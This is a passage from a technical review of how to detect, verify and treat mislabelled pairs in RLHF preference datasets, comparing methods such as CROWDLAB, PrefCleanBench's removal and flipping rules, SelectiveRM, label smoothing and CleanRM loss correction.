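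Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on photographs with labels from several people. Among the 100 worst-ranked labels, it found 18 to 21 times as many errors as random selection would, depending on the classifier. Ranking by the classifier's probability alone found 19 to 22 times as many, and ranking by the annotators' level of agreement alone found 6 times as many. Among the 500 worst-ranked labels, CROWDLAB found the most errors. The test included no preference data, and every photograph had a correct answer.

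Other methods estimate annotator reliability and rewards together from the comparisons. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward gap $\Delta$ by a reliability $\beta_s$ for annotator $s$, so the probability of the given label is $\sigma(\beta_s \Delta)$. A reliability of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 a random one, and −1 someone who consistently reports the opposite. They report that the method outperforms several alternatives and works well even with many random or hostile annotators.

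They compare it with an older model, Crowd-BT, in which an annotator follows the shared preference with probability $\beta_s$ and reverses it otherwise. If the reward gap favours the other response by 2, the probability that a label is such a reversal is

$$\frac{(1-\beta_s)\,\sigma(2)}{(1-\beta_s)\,\sigma(2) + \beta_s\,\sigma(-2)}$$

This is 28% for an annotator with a reliability of 0.95 and 65% for one with a reliability of 0.80, so the same silhouette score can mean different things for different annotators.

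But both models use the same underlying rewards for everyone. A careful person with unusual tastes often contradicts those rewards, so the models give them a low reliability estimate, and their labels look even more like errors. Huang and colleagues likewise assume one true preference per pair when they estimate reliability.

### Is the label unusual for this person?

A model that predicts each annotator's own choices can allow for differences in taste. The simplest version adds a personal term to the shared reward gap:

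$$P_s(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta + \delta_s)$$

The term $\delta_s$ measures how much more annotator $s$ favours this kind of response than the average annotator does. Shejole and colleagues describe a model of this form, BARP, in which each annotator can be biased towards a known group of items. For preference pairs, a group might be short responses or refusals.

Suppose the shared gap is −1.73, which gives the label a probability of 0.15 and a silhouette score of −0.70. If the annotator's other labels show a preference for this kind of response that adds 1.5 points to the gap, the gap becomes −0.23, the probability rises to 0.44, and the score rises to −0.11. The label is therefore not unusual for this annotator, although it is unusual for the dataset as a whole.

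A label that scores low under both the shared model and the annotator's personal model is unusual for that annotator, so it is more likely to be a slip. If the score is low only under the shared model, the annotator may have a minority taste or may consistently misread the instructions. The personal model learns a repeated mistake as readily as a taste, so someone still has to ask the annotator for a reason.

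The personal term must come from the annotator's *other* labels, so cross-validation has to spread each person's labels over several folds. To catch one person's repeated misreading, a team would instead keep all of that person's labels in one fold. Many annotators will also have too few relevant labels. With thirty pairs, a team can estimate how often someone prefers the shorter response only to within about 18 percentage points.

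The evidence from preference data is limited. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which uses stored facts about the person, predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences from participants it had not trained on. Existing reward models given the same facts averaged 58.8%. But only the new model had trained on comparisons from this study, so personal information may not explain the difference. The study didn't test whether such a model finds labelling errors.

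### One flagged pair with two outcomes

In the board-game pair from HH-RLHF, the user asked for "any others", and the annotator preferred the reply about board games to a list of other activities. Suppose the label has a silhouette score of −0.70, and the team collects the following evidence (all of it invented here):

| Evidence | First outcome: error | Second outcome: disagreement |
|---|---|---|
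| Two new annotators | Both prefer the list of activities | Both prefer the list of activities |
| Time on the original label | 4 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Reason written with the original label | "It gives lots of new ideas" | "They asked for other board games" |
| Same annotator a month later | Chooses the list of activities | Chooses board games again |
| Peers' view of the reason | It describes the other reply | Two of three find it reasonable |
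| Silhouette score from a personal model | −0.75 | −0.11 |

The two new votes are the same in both columns, so the majority vote and the CROWDLAB score are too. The annotator's reason is the strongest evidence. In the first outcome, it fits the reply that the annotator did not choose, which points to a wrong click, and the annotator's second answer supports this. In the second outcome, the annotator gives a defensible reading of "others" and sticks to it, so the label is valid even though two of the three people chose differently.

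Real cases will often be harder to classify. If the annotator changes their answer and writes "both are fine", the label was probably a non-attitude, and the team should record it as unresolved rather than as an error or a disagreement.

### A cheap order of collection

Collecting all this for every pair would be expensive. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on labels and explanations and 15 hours on validity judgements, or 164 hours for all four. At that rate, 10,000 items would take 3,280 hours. A team can save most of this by using the silhouette score to decide where to ask:

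1. Compute held-out silhouette scores for the whole dataset, which needs no human work.
2. Select the flagged pairs and a random control sample of unflagged ones, then mix them so that annotators can't tell which is which.
3. Get a label and a one-sentence reason for each pair from a new annotator. Ask the original annotator for the same after a few weeks, without showing the earlier answer.
4. Where the original annotator repeats a flagged choice, ask two peers whether the reason supports it.
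5. Record each flagged label as an error, a disagreement or unresolved.

With 1,000 flagged pairs and 300 controls, the third step takes about 135 hours at VariErr's speed of roughly three minutes per item. Peer review of 600 pairs adds about 36 hours. Preference pairs are usually longer than language-inference items, so the real times would be higher, but the saving should be similar.

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, offer a rule for when a second label is worth buying. It compares an item that has one label with an unlabelled item on which the classifier is equally confident. If the classifier contradicts the existing label, the rule prefers the second label when the classifier's evidence outweighs the annotator's. For preference pairs with CROWDLAB's weights, this becomes a cutoff on the silhouette score:

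$$s < -\frac{w_j}{w_M}(2P-1)$$

With the weights from the earlier example, the cutoff is −0.57, so the board-game label at −0.70 would qualify. The method gives lower priority to adding another label to a pair that already has many conflicting ones, where a written reason is probably more useful than another vote.

The control sample measures how inconsistent annotators ordinarily are. If they repeat 74% of their unflagged choices, then repeating 70% of their flagged ones means the screen has found few slips, while repeating only 40% means it has found many. Agreement rates for CROWDLAB should also come from the control sample, since flagged pairs would make annotators look less reliable than they are. The same sample can also be used for the audit of missed errors.

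The original annotators may no longer be available when a team screens an old dataset. New annotators can give reasons for a label, but these show only that the label is defensible, not why the original annotator chose it. A team still collecting data should record an annotator code, the display order and the time spent for each label, and ask for a written reason on at least a random sample.

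## Removing, flipping, relabelling or reweighting flagged labels

After flagging labels and gathering any further evidence, a team still has to decide what to do with each flagged label. It can remove the pair, flip the label, pay people to relabel the pair, or keep the pair but change its weight in training. Some of these treatments do little harm when a flag is wrong, while others add new errors to the data.

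### What each treatment does to one pair

Suppose a reward model trained on the rest of the data scores the response labelled as preferred 2 points below the other. The table shows the loss on this pair under each treatment and how strongly training pushes the reward gap $\Delta$. A positive push moves the gap towards the given label.

| Treatment | Loss on the pair | Push at a gap of −2 |
|---|---|---|
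| Keep the label | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.88 |
| Remove the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the label | $-\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | −0.12 |
| Down-weight to a quarter | $-\tfrac14\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.22 |
| Even soft label | $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | 0.38 |
| Loss correction for a 20% error rate | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac13\Delta$ | 1.21 |

Removing a flagged pair is justified if training is better off without it, while flipping its label is justified only if the given label is wrong and the opposite label is right. If the flag is wrong, removal loses one correct label, whereas flipping creates an error that no annotator made.

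Down-weighting assumes that the label is doubtful but still more likely right than wrong. Here it cuts the label's influence to a quarter, whether the label is right or wrong. A soft label splits the pair's weight between the two outcomes. An even split trains the reward model to score both responses equally, whereas removal teaches it nothing about the pair. For the piñata pair, the model would learn to score the description as highly as the instructions. Unlike the other methods, loss correction pushes the model harder towards the suspicious label, for reasons explained in its derivation below.

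Relabelling assumes that the reviewers are more reliable than the original annotator. They may keep the label, flip it, mark the pair as a tie or remove the pair.

In the earlier example of 10,000 labels, 500 are wrong, no pairs are contested, and the screening model picks the better response 80% of the time. The table gives the number of wrong labels after each treatment, assuming reviewers who relabel a pair are wrong 5% of the time.

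| Flagged labels | Errors among them | After removal | After flipping | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 (score below 0) | 400 | 100 of 7,700 (1.3%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 215 of 10,000 (2.2%) |
| 1,070 (confident learning) | 310 | 190 of 8,930 (2.1%) | 950 of 10,000 (9.5%) | 244 of 10,000 (2.4%) |
| 380 (lowest scores) | 190 | 310 of 9,620 (3.2%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 329 of 10,000 (3.3%) |

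Flipping lowers the error rate only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. With the loosest rule, flipping quadruples the error rate.

Removal gives low error rates in this table, but it also discards correct labels that contradict the screening model's mistakes. The screening model picks the worse response on 2,000 of the pairs. The loosest rule removes all 1,900 correct labels on these pairs because they contradict the model, and keeps the 100 wrong labels that agree with it. A reward model trained on the remaining data therefore has some evidence for the screening model's mistakes and none against them. Relabelling avoids this but requires reading 2,300 pairs.

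### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares removal with flipping on real preference data. It applies each cleaning method to four datasets, then trains the language model Llama3-8B on the result in two stages. The model first learns to imitate the chosen responses. It then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

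Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, and $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in this benchmark). The loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the frozen copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the expression in the outer brackets as the reward gap, so a DPO model can also serve as a reward model.

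Ten of the 13 methods come from five flagging rules, each with a version that removes the flagged pairs and a version that flips them:

- GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rates both responses from 1 to 10. The rule flags a pair if the rejected response gets the higher rating.
- Reward-gap filtering averages the gaps from eight models and flags a fixed percentage of pairs with the smallest averages.
- Six public reward models vote, and the rule flags a pair if all six prefer the rejected response.
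- The same six models vote, and the rule flags a pair if more than half prefer the rejected response.
- Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how little the prompt helps a language model to predict a response. The rule subtracts the rejected response's IFD from the chosen one's and flags the smallest differences.

The other three methods only remove pairs. One uses the IFD of the chosen response alone. The last two use neither the responses nor the label, and keep the 6,000 most complex or most diverse prompts according to tags that a language model assigns.

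Yeh and Li use two measures. The average reward is the mean score a separate reward model gives the trained model's responses. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 responses that win or tie when GPT-4o compares them with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. The table shows the average reward on each dataset and the range of win-tie rates.

| Flagging rule | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 | Win-tie rates |
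|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 | – |
| GPT-4o judge | Remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 | 47–73% |
| GPT-4o judge | Flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 | 51.5–62.5% |
| Reward gap | Remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 | 63.5–68% |
| Reward gap | Flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 | 46.5–69% |
| Unanimous vote | Remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 | 52–63% |
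| Unanimous vote | Flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 | 42–63% |
| Majority vote | Remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | Flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 | 49.5–69.5% |
| IFD difference | Remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 | 65–77% |
| IFD difference | Flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 | 47.5–66% |
| IFD of chosen response | Remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 | 38.5–67.5% |
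| Prompt complexity | Remove | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 | 55–78% |
| Prompt diversity | Remove | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 | 62.5–71% |

The win-tie rates look better than they are because they count ties as well as wins. Two equally good models that tie in 20% of comparisons each have a win-tie rate of 60%. With 200 comparisons, chance can also move a rate by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

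### What happened to reward-gap filtering

Reward-gap filtering is the most relevant method here because, with a single model, it ranks pairs exactly as the silhouette score does. Removing the pairs it flagged raised the average reward clearly on HH-RLHF, slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF and hardly at all on HelpSteer2, but lowered it on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li scored the labels with eight models that had trained on those same labels, so these results don't test held-out scores.

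Even the modest gains depend on hindsight. Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best outcome for each dataset. The average rewards for all four percentages were:

| Pairs removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
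| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

Only 6 of the 16 filtered datasets gave a higher average reward than no filtering. No single filtering percentage helped on more than two datasets. Yeh and Li conclude that the best percentage lies between 20% and 30%, but choosing 20% or 30% in advance would have lowered the reward on at least half of the datasets.

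The measured benefit also depends on the judge. Yeh and Li scored the same responses with two other reward models, and under both, reward-gap removal helped only on HH-RLHF.

The prompt-diversity method selects pairs without using their labels, and on HH-RLHF it keeps only about 6,000 of 160,800 pairs. Yet it produced a higher average reward than reward-gap removal on all four datasets. A rise in average reward after filtering is therefore poor evidence that the removed labels were wrong. A control that removes the same number of pairs at random would help separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of training on less data, but the benchmark's 13 methods don't include one.

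### Removal by majority vote

Removing the pairs that most of the six public reward models contradicted was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. It also raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset and other base models.

Yeh and Li credit the diversity of the judges. They read 50 HH-RLHF pairs that only the GPT-4o judge had flagged and 50 that only the majority vote had flagged. In most of these pairs, the two responses were of similar quality. Yeh and Li argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has about an even chance of keeping the pair, while a committee's votes are mixed, so the pair is more likely to be removed.

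A majority of six means at least four votes. If each model picks a response at random and independently, four or more vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge, not fewer. The explanation works only if the models tend to vote against the label together, perhaps because they share a preference, such as a dislike of the particular harm in the chosen response.

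The reward models that judge the results may also share the committee's preferences, and one of the alternative judges has the same design as a committee member. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and report strong agreement, but this was a small check on one dataset.

The unanimous vote produced the strangest result, since every pair it flags is also flagged by the majority vote. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the unanimously contradicted pairs cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273, while removing all the pairs flagged by the majority vote raised it to 8.478. The pattern is the same under the two alternative judges, so the models do behave differently. But Yeh and Li report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

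### Why flipping usually did worse

Five flagging rules on four datasets give 20 comparisons between removing flagged labels and flipping them. Removal led to the higher average reward in 16. Removal beat the uncleaned data in 13 of the 20 cases, and flipping did so in 3.

Yeh and Li point out that flipping a label repairs a pair only if the annotator chose the wrong response, so it doesn't help when both responses are harmful or false. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions, while many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Language models tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text, which stays in the dataset after the label is flipped. Some flagged labels were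 correct, so flipping them added errors.

The benchmark's first training stage may exaggerate the damage from flipping labels, because it trains the language model to imitate the preferred response, which after a flip is the one formerly rejected. A reward model doesn't learn to imitate responses, so a mistaken flip would only reverse one comparison. Yeh and Li measured trained assistants, not reward models, so it remains unclear how much flipping harms reward models.

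*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which introduced the reward-gap approach, found that flipping the lowest-gap labels improved the reward model. The experiment trained reward models on the low-gap pairs alone, before and after flipping, and did not compare flipping with removal, so it doesn't show that flipping is better, despite seeming to contradict these results. The improvement follows almost automatically from the fact that reward models trained on the original labels of these pairs did worse than chance on the validation set. Reversing every label in a Bradley-Terry training set reverses the sign of the best-fitting rewards, so a model with 40% accuracy should become one with about 60%.

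The same work contains better evidence for flipping at the extreme end of the ranking. Its researchers scored validation pairs with ten reward models, sorted them by average gap, and asked GPT-4 to label them too:

| Validation pairs | Agreement between the given label and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest gaps | 16.4% |
| Gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| 500 with the highest gaps | 95.6% |

These pairs were not in the reward models' training data, so the result is unusually direct support for ranking human preference labels by a held-out score. Flipping the 500 lowest-scoring labels would raise their agreement with GPT-4 to almost 84%. Flipping labels with gaps near zero would achieve nothing. However, GPT-4 and the reward models may both be biased towards majority preferences, in which case some of the 500 are valid labels that reflect minority preferences.

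### Leaving labels out during training

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, decides during training which labels to ignore, rather than removing a list fixed in advance. It uses pointwise labels, which record whether a single response is good, not which of two is better. The method is based on optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

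At each training step, the method matches recorded labels to the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching the label of response $i$ to the prediction for response $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z$ holds a response's features from a language model, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ is the loss between them. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the total and leaves out the most expensive remainder, which then has no effect on that training step.

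Suppose a batch contains ten very similar refusals, nine labelled good and one labelled bad. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the method would probably leave out the one labelled bad. This is useful if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but it discards a valid minority label if the annotator had a sound reason to dislike the refusal. The method cannot tell these cases apart. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on clean labels being more consistent with similar cases than noisy labels are.

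In tests with 20% of the labels flipped, SelectiveRM predicted the clean test labels better than ordinary training did. R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. It rose from 0.087 with ordinary training to 0.308 with SelectiveRM on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Leaving labels out accounts for most of the gain, since a version that left them out but ignored the similarity between responses reached 0.279 on HelpSteer.

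The method requires an estimate of how many labels to leave out. Pan and colleagues estimate the noise ratio with Cleanlab's software and set $\kappa$ to 1 minus that ratio. For HH-RLHF, the software flagged 125,334 of 321,600 cases, or 38.97%. The training set has 160,800 pairs, half the number of cases, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each pair and treated the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad.

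If so, the classifier scored each response without comparing it with its competitor. Even Yeh and colleagues' model, which could compare the two, disagreed with 28% of HH-RLHF's test labels. Classifier mistakes and contested pairs could therefore together explain most of the 39%. If 5% of the cases were slips and the software flagged all of them, 87% of the flagged labels would still not be slips.

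Used as intended, the estimate would make SelectiveRM ignore about two fifths of HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues did not report training on that dataset. They used the three datasets with the lowest estimated noise, where they could treat the original labels as correct and add known errors.

### Down-weighting and soft labels

The PAC ignores the evidence in the label itself, so it isn't the probability that a flagged label is wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives a label a PAC of 0.80 and 5% of labels are wrong. By the formula for the odds of an error in the section on choosing flags, the label has a 17% chance of being wrong. A suitable soft label gives 0.83 to the recorded choice and 0.17 to the other. Using the PAC instead would give the recorded choice 0.20, which is close to flipping the label.

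For contested pairs, the natural soft label is the share of votes each response received. It carries the same information as keeping every annotator's label and requires no new annotation if the votes are on record.

A cruder option, called label smoothing, applies the same soft label to every pair and needs no flags. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* writes the loss as

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

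where $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss on a pair is lowest at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, so training no longer rewards ever larger gaps. The researchers found that soft labels helped considerably when they trained a reward model only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences.

Label smoothing seems to have little effect on ordinary mixtures of data. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested it as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained two small language models as reward models on 40,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and evaluated them on four benchmarks. Compared with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, label smoothing raised accuracy in 7 of the 16 comparisons, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 2. They did not test softening only the flagged labels, which might still help.

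### Loss correction with a separate error rate for each case

Loss correction keeps every label and changes the loss so that label errors cancel on average. *CleanRM* (2026), which shares several researchers with SelectiveRM, describes a version in which each case has its own error rates. Its labels are also pointwise. Let $\mu$ be the probability that annotators record a truly good response as bad, and $\nu$ the probability that they record a truly bad one as good.

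Take one response. Write $\ell_1$ for the ordinary loss if its label is "good" and $\ell_0$ for the loss if its label is "bad". The aim is to find corrected losses $\tilde\ell_1$ and $\tilde\ell_0$ whose average over possible recording errors equals the loss on the true label. If the response is truly good, its label is "good" with probability $1-\mu$ and "bad" with probability $\mu$. If it is truly bad, the probabilities are $\nu$ and $1-\nu$. This gives two equations:

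$$\ell_1 = \mu\tilde\ell_0 + (1-\mu)\tilde\ell_1, \qquad \ell_0 = (1-\nu)\tilde\ell_0 + \nu\tilde\ell_1$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\nu$ and the second by $\mu$, then subtracting, eliminates $\tilde\ell_0$. The same steps with $1-\mu$ and $\nu$ eliminate $\tilde\ell_1$. The solutions are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\ell_1 - \mu\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\ell_0 - \nu\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

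Suppose $\mu = 0.3$, $\nu = 0.1$, and the reward model gives the response a probability of 0.8 of being good. Then $\ell_1 = 0.22$ and $\ell_0 = 1.61$, and the corrected losses are −0.47 and 1.84. If the response is truly good, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22, which equals the loss on the true label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.64.

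For a preference pair on which errors are equally likely in both directions, with probability $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

The second term pushes the network further towards the recorded label, which explains the last row of the first table. Wrong labels shrink the gaps, and this extra push restores them, assuming correct labels outnumber wrong ones on similar pairs. Loss correction therefore doesn't reduce the effect of any particular wrong label. When a dataset has only one label per pair, a network that memorises a pair can also make this loss fall without limit by enlarging the gap, so training has to stop early or restrict large scores in some other way.

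The correction is least stable where errors are most common. With $\mu = \nu = 0.45$, the two corrected losses in the numerical example would be −6.0 and 7.8, so flipping a single label would change the loss by almost 14 points. A method that misclassifies an evenly contested case as noisy would produce similarly large changes in that case's loss.

CleanRM estimates the error rates with a small network and a set of clean labels. The network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response, and CleanRM uses them to convert the recorded label $r$ (1 or 0) into an estimate of the true label, $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$. It then uses optimal transport to compare these estimates with the clean labels of similar responses, and trains the network to make the two sets match as closely as possible.

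The results below are R-squared values on clean test data. The strongest competing method, TrainRef, also used clean labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all cases | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

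Using a single error rate loses almost half of the improvement on HelpSteer, so separate rates evidently matter. Assistants trained with the corrected reward model were also safer. On HarmBench, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 for safety, compared with 0.665 after training with the uncorrected reward model.

However, the errors in these experiments were simulated. The researchers treated the original ratings as correct, converted them to good or bad, set aside 5% as the clean set and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip depended on another reward model's prediction for the response. A network working from similar features can probably learn this pattern more easily than the causes of real mistakes. The clean set came from the same ratings, so its labels were assumed to be correct, whereas a real team would have some doubt about its verified labels. *CleanRM* lists preference pairs as future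 work.

Yeh and Li also trained models on real preference pairs with rDPO, a variant of DPO that corrects the loss with a single error rate. On uncleaned data, rDPO had a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets (4.240 against 6.001 on HH-RLHF, for example). A poorly chosen error rate or the assumption that every pair has the same error rate could have caused this.

### Matching the treatment to the evidence

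Yeh and Li note that they cannot count missed errors or wrongly flagged labels in their benchmark, because no one knows the true labels. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels. A team can do this on a small scale with its own audit sample. It can set the verified pairs aside and train three reward models: one on the treated data, one on the original data, and one on data with the same number of pairs removed at random. It can then compare how well they predict the verified labels. The team should also store the given label next to the treated one, so that it can undo a treatment that fails.

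Until such tests exist, the evidence supports flipping a label only when someone has confirmed that it is wrong. Removing flagged labels that no one has checked is safer than flipping them, as long as the team keeps their number small.

| What the team knows | Treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error: reviewers found no valid reason for the label | Replace it with the checked label, which may be a tie | Reviewers may share a blind spot |
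| Likely error: very low held-out score, but nobody has checked it | Relabel it. If that costs too much, remove it or use a soft label based on the estimated error probability | Losing correct labels on hard or unusual pairs |
| Contested pair: annotators gave valid reasons for different choices | Keep every label, or use the share of votes as a soft label | Keeping a few slips among the minority labels |
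| Bad prompt: the request is empty or lacks needed information, and neither response is useful | Remove the pair, or rewrite the prompt and collect new responses | Losing practice with vague requests, which real users also make |
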